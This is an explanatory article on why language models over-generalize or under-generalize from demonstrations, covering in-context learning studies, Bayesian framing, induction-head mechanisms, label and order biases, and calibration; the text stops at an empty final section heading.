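# How language models over-generalize from illustrative examples

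## What can go wrong when a model learns from an example?

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, and people steer it largely by example. A company that wants brief, courteous answers to complaints can show the model four complaints with a good reply to each, and the model will usually answer a fifth complaint well. But the four replies also share features the company didn't mean to teach, such as their length, their opening phrase and perhaps the product they discuss, and the model may reproduce any of these where nobody wants them. Over-generalization means applying something taken from examples to cases where their author did not want it. Under-generalization is the opposite fault, failing to apply the intended lesson to cases that differ from the examples.

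### How an example reaches a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers that developers first set by pre-training. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Predicting well requires skills beyond phrasing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs some version of long multiplication. A chatbot generates text in the same way. The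 software formats the conversation as a script with a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's next lines.

Examples enter this process in three ways. The most direct is through the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. A prompt can include demonstrations, which are example inputs paired with the outputs they should get. Picking up a task from these demonstrations is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, so the demonstrations have no effect once they are removed from the prompt. Marks and colleagues describe an early method for creating an AI assistant that relied only on in-context learning, with fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant placed before the user's question.

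Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. This changes the model's weights, so the effects last into later conversations, including ones that look nothing like the fine-tuning data. Developers use it to set a model's default behaviour, which is how it behaves unless prompted otherwise.

In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers serve as the examples, so nobody has to write any. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes similar answers more probable. Accidental features of the rewarded answers can become more common too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's habit of using creature metaphors grew out of a reward for a nerdy, playful style.

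A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation that is written mainly for human readers and includes a few worked examples. Each example shows a prompt with a response that complies and, usually, one that does not.

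### Many rules fit the same examples

No finite set of examples can by itself determine the intended rule, which is the lesson an author has in mind, because many rules fit the same examples. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, take a function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and reveal that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The other sixteen inputs have nineteen possible outputs each, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) agree with the three revealed values. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but exactly one in nineteen of these functions sends it there, and just as many send it to 9. One that sends 0 to 9 is a fairly simple cubic, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps around at 19.

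A learner that initially treats every function as equally likely would learn nothing about 0 from the three observations. To beat chance, it has to favour some rules before it sees any data. Statisticians call this preference an inductive bias or, when they express it in probabilities, a prior. Ebtekar and colleagues show that past experience does not remove the need for one, because guessing the next problem from earlier problems repeats the same counting exercise.

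What a model learns from ambiguous examples therefore depends on which rule it tends to favour. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured this tendency in two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Their prompts held sixteen correctly labelled demonstrations that two rules explained equally well. For example, if every text labelled 1 is a favourable film review and every text labelled 0 is an unfavourable restaurant review, the label could stand for the sentiment or the subject. The researchers then tested the model on texts where the two rules disagree, such as praise for a restaurant. Both versions mostly used the sentiment. They differed on tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The original version tended to use surface features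 that the examples were not meant to teach, such as how many words the two sentences shared. The version with extra training on following instructions used the meaning.

### Four ways to miss the intended rule

Suppose a developer writes three demonstrations for an assistant. The questions are about the ingredients of a soup, the steps in baking bread, and the knives a beginner should own, and each reply is a bulleted list. The developer wants the assistant to use a list when there are several items.

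The assistant may copy surface features. If all three lists happen to have five bullets and open with "Here's what you need", new answers may do the same even when they don't need to. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect something similar early in fine-tuning. A format varies little, so a model can learn it from a few examples, while getting the content right takes many more. The paper presents this as a toy model for intuition, not a measurement of real networks.

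The model may also copy the mix of answers in its examples. If the developer had included one plain reply, three of the four demonstrations would show a list, and the assistant might then produce lists about three-quarters of the time, whatever the question. This can also happen with labels, where researchers call it majority-label bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) isolates this bias in a language-model judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. The study varied only the balance of Yes and No verdicts among the judge's demonstrations, so that a bias would show as a shift in the share of answers accepted.

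A model may extend an example's lesson too far, such as by answering "What is the capital of Peru?" with a single bullet point. After fine-tuning, over-generalization can go well beyond formatting. Marks and colleagues argue that training a model on a reply makes it more likely to act as the sort of character who would give that reply. This is how they explain why a model that learned archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states. They call such a character a persona, a bundle of traits that tend to occur together.

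The model may instead under-generalize. All three questions were about cooking, so the assistant uses lists only for recipes and puts the seven steps for resetting a router in one paragraph.

A single wrong answer can fall under two of these headings. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave seventeen openly available models a small invented grammar in which, for instance, the ending -or marks something big, -il something small, -um a single thing and -nak several. The demonstrations covered three of the four combinations, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the researchers then asked for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while reusing the ending of the closest demonstration gives "wug-or-um". Comparing only these two answers, six models put at least 70% of the probability on the copied form, eight put at most 30% on it, and three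 fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh as large, favoured the correct form. In further tests, the researchers could steer the Pythia models toward combinations already in the prompt but rarely toward the missing one. The Pythia models had therefore both copied an ending and failed to extend the rule to a new case. All seventeen models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the proportions may be quite different among the strongest models.

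### Weighing the rules against the examples

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a compact way to describe all this:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

P(rule) is the prior, the probability of a rule before seeing any examples. P(examples | rule) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing exactly these examples if the rule held. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, P(rule | examples), one multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate rule, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

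In a simplified version of the developer's example, only two rules could explain the three lists. "Always use a list" has a prior probability of 0.6, perhaps because the model's earlier training was full of lists, and "use a list when there are several items" has 0.4. Every question so far had several items, so both rules predict the three demonstrations equally well, and their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Thirty more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't change them.

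The developer adds a fourth demonstration, which answers the question about Peru in a plain sentence. That reply has a probability of 0.05 under "always use a list", which allows for occasional exceptions, and 0.9 under "use a list when there are several items".

| Rule | Prior | Probability of the plain sentence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use a list | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | about 8% |
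| Use a list when there are several items | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | about 92% |

If the model's answers followed these probabilities, one demonstration would raise the chance of a plain sentence in reply to the next one-fact question from 39% to 83%. Donoway and colleagues describe an extreme version, which they call hypothesis collapse, in which a single example is compatible with only one of many candidate rules and so removes all the uncertainty. They mention the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. One demonstration may be enough to show which kind of response the task calls for.

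The model's prior can weaken the effect of even a well-chosen example. With a prior of 0.99 on "always use a list", the same fourth demonstration would still leave the probability of that rule at about 85%, and a second one like it would lower it to 23%. Si and colleagues found something similar in GPT-3. Demonstrations that clearly favoured one rule worked best when the model had no strong initial preference. The instruction-trained version kept using sentiment even when the demonstrations pointed to punctuation, and in a separate test, an explicit instruction to use punctuation did not change that.

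The table also omits any rule that nobody thought of. One such rule, "Use a list for questions about cooking", fits both the three lists and the plain sentence about Peru. The fourth demonstration therefore helps a lot to prevent over-generalization but doesn't help rule out this narrower misreading. To rule it out, the developer needs a demonstration that uses a list to answer a question about something other than food.

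All of this is a model of the problem, not a description of what networks compute. Researchers use the same form for theory. For example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats in-context learning as inference over hidden concepts that a model acquired in pre-training. But a trained model has no written list of rules with a probability beside each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the process "amortized" inference, meaning that pre-training builds a procedure whose predictions approximate the Bayesian ones, and the model later reuses it without working through the formula.

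The approximation is better under some conditions than others. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) gave language models regression problems, in which the task is to predict a number from other numbers and the ideal Bayesian answer is known exactly. The prompts included a description of the solution as well as demonstrations. When the models answered without reasoning first, they all made far less use of a highly specific description than the ideal predictor would. When they reasoned first, most came close to the ideal. The formula is a decent guide to which examples can distinguish two rules, but it is a poor basis for predicting exact rates, such as that a particular model will use a list 83% of the time.

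### Why it matters to people who write examples

Someone writing a prompt has the easiest job, because they can fix a mistake with one edit. Adding more examples of the kind that already worked can achieve very little, by the arithmetic above. The writer can also state the rule in words, which changes the prior. In the idealized problem that Nguyen and colleagues analyse, with five unknown coefficients, a precise and fully reliable description helps an ideal predictor as much as about 106 demonstrations. If one description in ten concerns the wrong task, a description given before any demonstrations is equivalent to fewer than five. After a hundred demonstrations, which help to show whether the description applies, it is equivalent to more than eighty. This is a fair argument for supplying both a description and demonstrations.

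People who build training sets have less room for error, because what the model learns is stored in its weights and may affect its behavior in situations very different from the training data. Good results during training are only limited evidence that the model learned what was intended. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. The assistant is in the same position after three lists.

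Specification writers have to teach a lot with a few examples. OpenAI prefers hard cases near a decision boundary, where different readings of a principle call for different responses, and the formula supports that choice. It also wants the examples to model good tone and style, so each one teaches more than the principle it illustrates. In one example, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply mentions that the industry is heavily regulated and then supplies the plan, while the rejected reply asks the user to deal with ethical questions first. A human reader sees that the example is about not moralizing, but a model could also learn to open business plans with a remark about regulation.

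The examples can also reach a model quite directly, because the automated grader that OpenAI uses to check compliance has the Model Spec in its instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 2026 revision. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objected that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach what the Spec asks for in difficult cases. If he is right, those examples have the same weakness as the developer's three lists, because every plausible rule already predicts their answers.

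## What do models take from the examples in a prompt?

Adding demonstrations to a prompt usually improves a model's answers, but researchers have disagreed about why. The model may work out the task from the pairs of inputs and outputs, or it may have already learned the task in pre-training and use the demonstrations only to identify which task the prompt calls for. If the second explanation is right, correcting a wrong demonstration may change the answers very little, while changing the wording or layout may change them a lot.

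### Random labels did little harm

The best-known evidence that demonstrations only point to a task comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each prompt contained sixteen demonstrations of a task such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech or answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers replaced every label with one chosen at random from the possible labels, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". For nearly all the models, scores fell by no more than five percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

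Other changes reduced performance more. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Showing only the texts, or only the labels, was generally no better than showing no demonstrations. The models evidently used the demonstrations mainly for the type of text, the possible answers and the format, and much less for which text went with which label.

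Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up this pairing, the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, but that is too strong as a general claim. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance. The averages also hide a lot of variation. For example, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial texts. And any model trained on the web has seen the tested tasks many times, so the results give little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

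### Recognizing a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the look of the examples and applies what it knows from pre-training. In task learning, it learns a pairing of inputs and labels that it did not get from pre-training.

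Random labels isolate recognition because the pairs carry no information. To isolate learning, the researchers removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as numbers. They randomly reassigned the symbols for every prompt, so "0" might stand for a favourable review in one prompt and an unfavourable one in the next, and a model could succeed only by using the pairs.

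They ran both tests on sixteen classification datasets with three families of models. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models got bigger or the prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about ten points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large models improved steadily with more examples. With sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with the symbols as with ordinary, correct labels. Min and colleagues had run most of their experiments on models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, the sizes at which random labels reduce accuracy least.

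Pan and colleagues caution that a large model might recognize that the texts differ in sentiment, which it already understands, and then need to learn only that "0" stands for the unfavourable ones. That is much easier than learning an unfamiliar task. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. By combining the two abilities adaptively, the researchers got two small models to outperform a single model with more than twice their parameters.

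### How a network continues a pattern

Researchers now understand some of the mechanism behind this fairly well. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text in a stack of layers and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Its attention heads copy information from the lists of earlier tokens into the list of a later one.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Nadia Petrov", and the name "Nadia" comes up again a page later. Treating each name as one token, the circuit works like this:

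1. At "Petrov", a head in an early layer records that the preceding token was "Nadia".
2. At the second "Nadia", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, searches for a position with that record and finds "Petrov".
3. The induction head copies "Petrov" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It helps a model keep track of names, continue a table or follow a layout it has seen only in the prompt.

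It also explains some unwanted copying. The developer's three replies all open with "Here's what you need", so the marker that begins a fourth reply matches three earlier markers, each followed by "Here's". An induction head would therefore promote "Here's" again, then "what", and so on through the phrase, whether or not the developer meant the model to learn it.

Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that looser versions of the circuit, which match similar as well as identical tokens, account for most in-context learning. In the models they followed through training, induction heads appeared abruptly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Disabling the heads in small models sharply reduced that ability. The researchers stressed that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

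Later work has narrowed the proposal. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output works as a compact code for the task. Adding that code to a network's internal state can make it perform the task with no demonstrations. The study covered twelve models of up to seven billion parameters, with ten demonstrations per prompt. When the researchers disabled induction heads but left the main function-vector heads intact, models above one billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when they disabled heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. The disagreement with the earlier work is mostly about measurement. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads matter more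 for that in all but the smallest models. Many function-vector heads also start out as induction heads early in training, so the simple circuit may be a step toward the more abstract one.

Models can also copy an example's words separately from its meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found one set of heads that copies token by token and another that copies whole words or names as units of meaning. When 32 heads in the first set were disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it otherwise repeated exactly. Disabling heads in the second set harmed translation but left verbatim copying intact. The mechanisms are more complicated in larger networks, but the principle of retrieving tokens by matching earlier text still applies, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research.

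*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced the whole process for one narrow task in three base models, which are models not trained as chat assistants. The prompts paired sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. About twenty attention heads write the class of each sentence into the position of the label that follows it. About ninety other heads are in effect induction heads that match on meaning. They compare a new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the labels of those that match.

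In this setting, the pairing matters a lot. In one test with six demonstrations, replacing a single sentence with one of the opposite class cut the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18, while replacing it with another sentence of the same class made almost no difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, the class change lowered the odds by only about a fifth. When the labels were ordinary words for the classes, the same kinds of heads carried the part of the model's preference that came from the demonstrations, and other components carried the part that came from the words' usual meaning. At least for this task, the models used the pairs and their prior knowledge at the same time.

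### When every example has the same label

Random labels usually include every possible answer. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. The main task was to label short descriptions as "dog" or "cat". All eight demonstrations had the same label, say "cat", and the test item described a dog. The study used six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and counted an answer as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

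Four of the six models got every item wrong, and the other two scored 1% and 12%. With a balanced mix of labels, the six scored between 51% and 86%, with the three smallest barely above guessing. The contrast is most convincing for Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to zero. Liu repeated the test on three of the models with labels for sentiment, temperature and size, and accuracy was below 15% every time.

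A little variety in the labels made a big difference. Qwen3-8B got 42% of the items right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but none right when all eight labels were "cat". The position of the "dog" label also matters. The other models' accuracy declined more gradually.

Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of five short nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". Across four models, these words together received 42–67% of the next-token probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu's explanation is that a model treats whatever appears in the label position as the complete list of permitted answers, and that a single repeated label is the extreme case, a list with one entry.

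Models can apparently add to the list of labels in a prompt when those labels suggest an obvious category. In a version of the experiment with four animals, Liu left "dog" out of the demonstrations but kept "cat", "bird" and "fish". Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" an average probability of 35% on the dog items, and Qwen3-8B gave it 41%. The result with nonsense labels is also less strange than it may look, since a person who saw eight descriptions labelled with made-up words would be unlikely to answer "dog" either.

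It is also unclear whether the models were reasoning badly. Eight "cat" labels fit the rule "always answer cat" perfectly, so a Bayesian learner should take that rule seriously. Liu accepts this but argues that activity inside the network counts against it as an explanation of the models' answers. The evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-scoring step to its state at an earlier layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has sixteen layers, "dog" was ahead on nearly all the dog items around layers 9 to 11, whether the labels were uniform or balanced. With uniform labels, it was ahead on none of them by layer 14, while with balanced labels it ended ahead on 49%. Liu interprets this as later layers overriding a correct answer.

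In a second experiment to help locate the change, Liu reran the uniform prompts in Pythia-1B but replaced the output of the attention heads in three of its sixteen layers with the same heads' output on matching balanced prompts. This raised the probability of "dog" from 5% to 43%, almost exactly its value with balanced labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, it took replacements in five layers to close 89% of the gap.

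These replacements are good evidence about where the demonstrations take effect, but weaker evidence that the model had already reached the right answer. The accuracy measure counts only items whose answer is "dog", so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for any input would score just as well. With balanced prompts, about half of the correct answers were also lost in the later layers. A network that uses evidence properly could still favour one answer in its middle layers and another at the end.

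How widely the effect applies is uncertain. Two instruction-trained models also showed it with plain-text prompts, with gaps of 52 to 87 points between balanced and uniform labels. Putting the examples in the usual chat format, which marks the user and assistant turns, reduced the gap to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Liu tested only one model family at eight billion parameters and no larger models. Today's leading chat models may well be much less vulnerable. But a company has a problem if it sorts complaints with a small base model and its software retrieves eight past complaints all marked "urgent". More examples of the same kind probably won't fix it, since sixteen uniform examples worked no better than eight in Pythia-1B.

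### When two features fit equally well

Uniform labels leave out information the model needs. Varied, correct labels can also leave the task ambiguous. Si and colleagues gave demonstrations that two rules explained equally well to two versions of GPT-3, and the models did not always prefer one rule. When the texts were online comments, neither version showed a clear preference between labeling them by toxicity and labeling them by another feature, such as length or the religion mentioned.

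The same study compared ways of shifting a model's preference between rules, and the results bear on whether demonstrations teach a model a new rule or point it to one it already knows. In one task, the model could label pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second or by genre, such as government documents or fiction. The instruction-trained GPT-3 initially followed genre in 29% of the test cases where the two rules disagreed. Changing eight demonstrations, half of the total, so that only genre fitted raised this to 66%. Leaving the demonstrations ambiguous and instead using label words that hinted at genre raised it to 96%.

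The order reversed for features that have little to do with meaning. When the intended rule concerned sentence length, suggestive label words slightly reduced its use, from 27% to 23%, and informative examples raised it to 40%. So the model could respond to the pairs, but only weakly, which looks a lot like task recognition with a little task learning.

Syntax provides another test, because a rule about word order and a rule about grammatical structure can give the same result on every simple sentence. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a model could move either the first "is" or the main verb to the front. Only the second rule works for "The dog that is barking is hungry". *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models infer structure from demonstrations or rely on superficial cues, using transformation tasks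 that depend on syntax and a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families varied widely in how well they generalized. The make-up of the pre-training data and the kind of supervision explained more of the variation than size did, and models whose pre-training data included code generalized better.

Model size also did not explain the results of Yang and colleagues' test with an invented grammar. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, and a current model may not share GPT-3's preferences. The more durable lesson is that a model's size is a poor predictor of which reading of an ambiguous prompt it will follow, so a developer has to test the model on cases where the readings lead to different answers.

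### Format without skill

Models seem to pick up the format of a demonstration more easily than any other part of it. When Liu used "very positive" and "very negative" as labels, the probability that an answer would begin with "very" rose from under 0.1% to between 74% and 98%, whichever sentiment the examples favoured. Learning the format may not improve performance on the task at all.

Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*, found that examples improved formatting much more than task performance in six models that accept sound as well as text. The tasks included transcribing speech and identifying a speaker's emotion, and the replies had to follow a format, such as all capital letters. Although the prompt already stated the format in words, adding one example raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 60% to 99% in Phi-4-Multimodal and from 67% to 98%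 in BLSP-Emo. Performance on the tasks barely changed, and further examples did not help much either.

The researchers then tested two of the models with all the instructions removed and the labels shuffled among the recordings. Formatting was unaffected, and emotion recognition stayed about the same. Transcription got noticeably worse, so the pairing did matter for that task, presumably because a model can't guess a transcript from a short list of possible answers. Models also followed the format less reliably when they had to learn it from examples alone. When the researchers removed the written format rule, compliance fell in every model, in one case from 99% to 71% with several examples in the prompt. Some of the failure to learn the tasks may be specific to audio, which these models handle less well than text.

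Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *LittleLearner* by controlling what their model could have learned beforehand. They trained a five-billion-parameter model from scratch on text filtered to American elementary school level (through grade 5), then gave it math problems from within and beyond that level, with worked examples in three styles.

| Examples in the prompt | Average answer length (characters) | Correct, up to grade 5 | Correct, above grade 5 |
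|---|---|---|---|
| None | 352 | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in full sentences | 374 | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Solutions as bare equations | 99 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Final answers only | 41 | 9.2% | 0.2% |

Answer length closely tracked the length of the examples. Examples with full solutions modestly improved accuracy on the easier problems. No style of example improved accuracy on problems above grade 5, as one would expect if examples could only bring out skills the model already had.

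The short examples hurt the model's performance even on material it had been trained on. When the examples gave only final answers, it solved about a quarter as many of the elementary problems as it did with no examples. It probably copied their brevity and skipped the written steps it needed to reach the answer. Li and colleagues note that in-context learning may be weaker in a model of this size than in the largest ones. Models that reason in a separate step before they reply would probably lose less from short examples, since a short reply would not limit their reasoning.

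## How much do the order, balance and formatting of examples matter?

A learner that followed Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion from independent examples in any order, because multiplying their probabilities gives the same product. Punctuation shouldn't matter either, if every example uses the same layout. But the balance of labels can be real evidence. If three of the last four complaints were urgent, it is reasonable to lean toward "urgent" when the next one is unclear. In early experiments, models departed from this ideal by tens of percentage points. The effects in newer studies are mostly much smaller, and part of the original problem came from how researchers scored the answers.

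### Three biases in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. In the version with 2.7 billion parameters, changing only the order of four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With just two reviews, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when the positive one did. The researchers attributed this instability to three biases.

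Majority-label bias, the pull toward the most frequent answer in the prompt, also affects questions without a fixed set of answers. In a test of factual recall, with prompts such as "Obama was born in", half of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four answers in the demonstrations, although a repeat was correct for only a quarter of the items. The bias also explains why one demonstration can be worse than none. When GPT-3 sorted descriptions into fourteen topics, a single demonstration lowered its accuracy from 36% to 26% because the model kept repeating that demonstration's label.

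Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. When the prompt showed three positive reviews followed by one negative review, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so in this case recency outweighed the majority label. In the factual recall test, the model overused the answers from the last two demonstrations by 14 and 16 percentage points, and those from the first two by about 8 points each.

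Common-token bias is a model's tendency to favour words that were frequent in pre-training. On the fourteen-topic task, where every topic was equally common, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist" without seeing any demonstrations. Better examples would therefore not remove the cause, but different label words might.

### Correcting the bias with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases together usually shift all of a model's answers toward one label. With one prompt, GPT-3 could tell positive reviews from negative ones but labeled far too many positive because the usual 50% cut-off was too low. Accepting "positive" only when its probability exceeded 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

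Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without any extra labelled data:

1. Keep the prompt as it is, but replace the new review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string.
2. Record the probability of each label. An unbiased model would split them evenly, but with one positive and one negative demonstration, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive.
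3. For each real review, divide each label's probability by the one recorded in step 2, and choose the label with the larger result.

In symbols, the corrected probability of a label y is

q(y) ∝ P(y | real input) / P(y | empty input)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" for an empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the empty input gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33, which rescale to about 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from positive to negative. With two labels, this correction is the same as raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

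Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With no demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 went from 43.9% to 73.9% at sorting news by topic. Calibration helped little where the model already did well, as with film reviews and four demonstrations (93.6% to 94.3%). The choice of empty input also matters. In one test, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the empty input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man".

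Calibration assumes that all labels should be equally likely when the model has no information about the input. If most complaints are urgent, it discards useful information. It also can't help a model that has learned the wrong rule. With two labels and a fixed prompt, calibration moves the cut-off but never changes which of two reviews the model rates as more positive.

### Reordering and reformatting

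Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. No order was consistently good across models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. The rankings of the 24 orders for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

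On some tasks, larger models' accuracy varied less across prompts. The standard deviation of the largest GPT-3's accuracy (roughly, the typical distance from its average) was 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

Most of the bad orders failed because the model gave one label far too often. Calibration raised accuracy substantially, but accuracy still varied a lot with the order, so a misplaced cut-off was probably not the whole problem. Because bad orders tended to produce lopsided answers, Lu and colleagues had the model generate unlabelled test inputs and picked the orders that spread its answers most evenly over the labels. This improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average across eleven tasks.

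Layout could matter as much as order. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and varied only separators, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. They tested several open models on 53 tasks, with ten random layouts for each task. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest, in LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. In a task that sorted passages by type of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Bigger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

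GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points between the best and worst of 320 layouts. Trying more layouts can widen this gap but can't narrow it, so this is a milder effect than 7.5 points over ten layouts. The gap was still large on some tasks, reaching 56 points. Layout also affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points with one layout, the other model led by at least two points with another layout about 14% of the time.

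### Is the fault in the model or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. If the correct choice is B and a model answers "Option 2", a scoring method that looks only for the letter B, or only compares the probabilities of the four letters, can mark it wrong. Different instructions lead to different phrasings, so measured accuracy can change a lot even when the model chooses the same answers.

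They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with twelve versions of the instructions on each of six benchmarks. Where they could, they scored the answers both with the conventional method and with a second language model that judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, using the second model as the judge reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the twelve versions from 28 points to 0.5. It also made the ranking of the four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between versions from 0.30 to 0.92. The older Llama-2-7B-Chat showed a similar drop in standard deviation, from 14 points to 2, so the improvement is due to better scoring rather than newer models.

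This is strong evidence about the wording of instructions, but weaker evidence about demonstrations, which most of the prompts did not include. The mathematics benchmark is a partial exception, because the researchers changed its demonstrations along with the wording. Accuracy on it stayed fairly steady even under the conventional method, which could recognize equivalent expressions.

Individual answers can also change while the average stays steady. When people checked 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve versions, 73% of the questions were answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was only 52%. So someone who rewords a single difficult question may still get a different result.

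Sclar and colleagues had already compared two scoring methods. When an answer had to begin with exactly the expected text, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points. The share fell to 11% when they compared the probabilities of the valid answers instead. Strict matching therefore explains about half of these large changes. Hua and colleagues would object that comparing probabilities also distorts the results, and their ARC-Challenge figures support that objection.

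The scoring argument explains much less of the bias in GPT-3. A model that calls a favourable review "negative" is wrong under any scoring method, and the bad orders in Lu and colleagues' experiments led models to give one valid label too often, not to phrase correct answers oddly. The scoring artefact probably explains most of the effect of instruction wording on chat models and little of the effect of order and balance. Odd phrasing can also be a real fault outside the laboratory. If a company's software accepts only the exact word "urgent", a model that writes "This one is urgent" has failed to route the complaint.

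### Order in newer models

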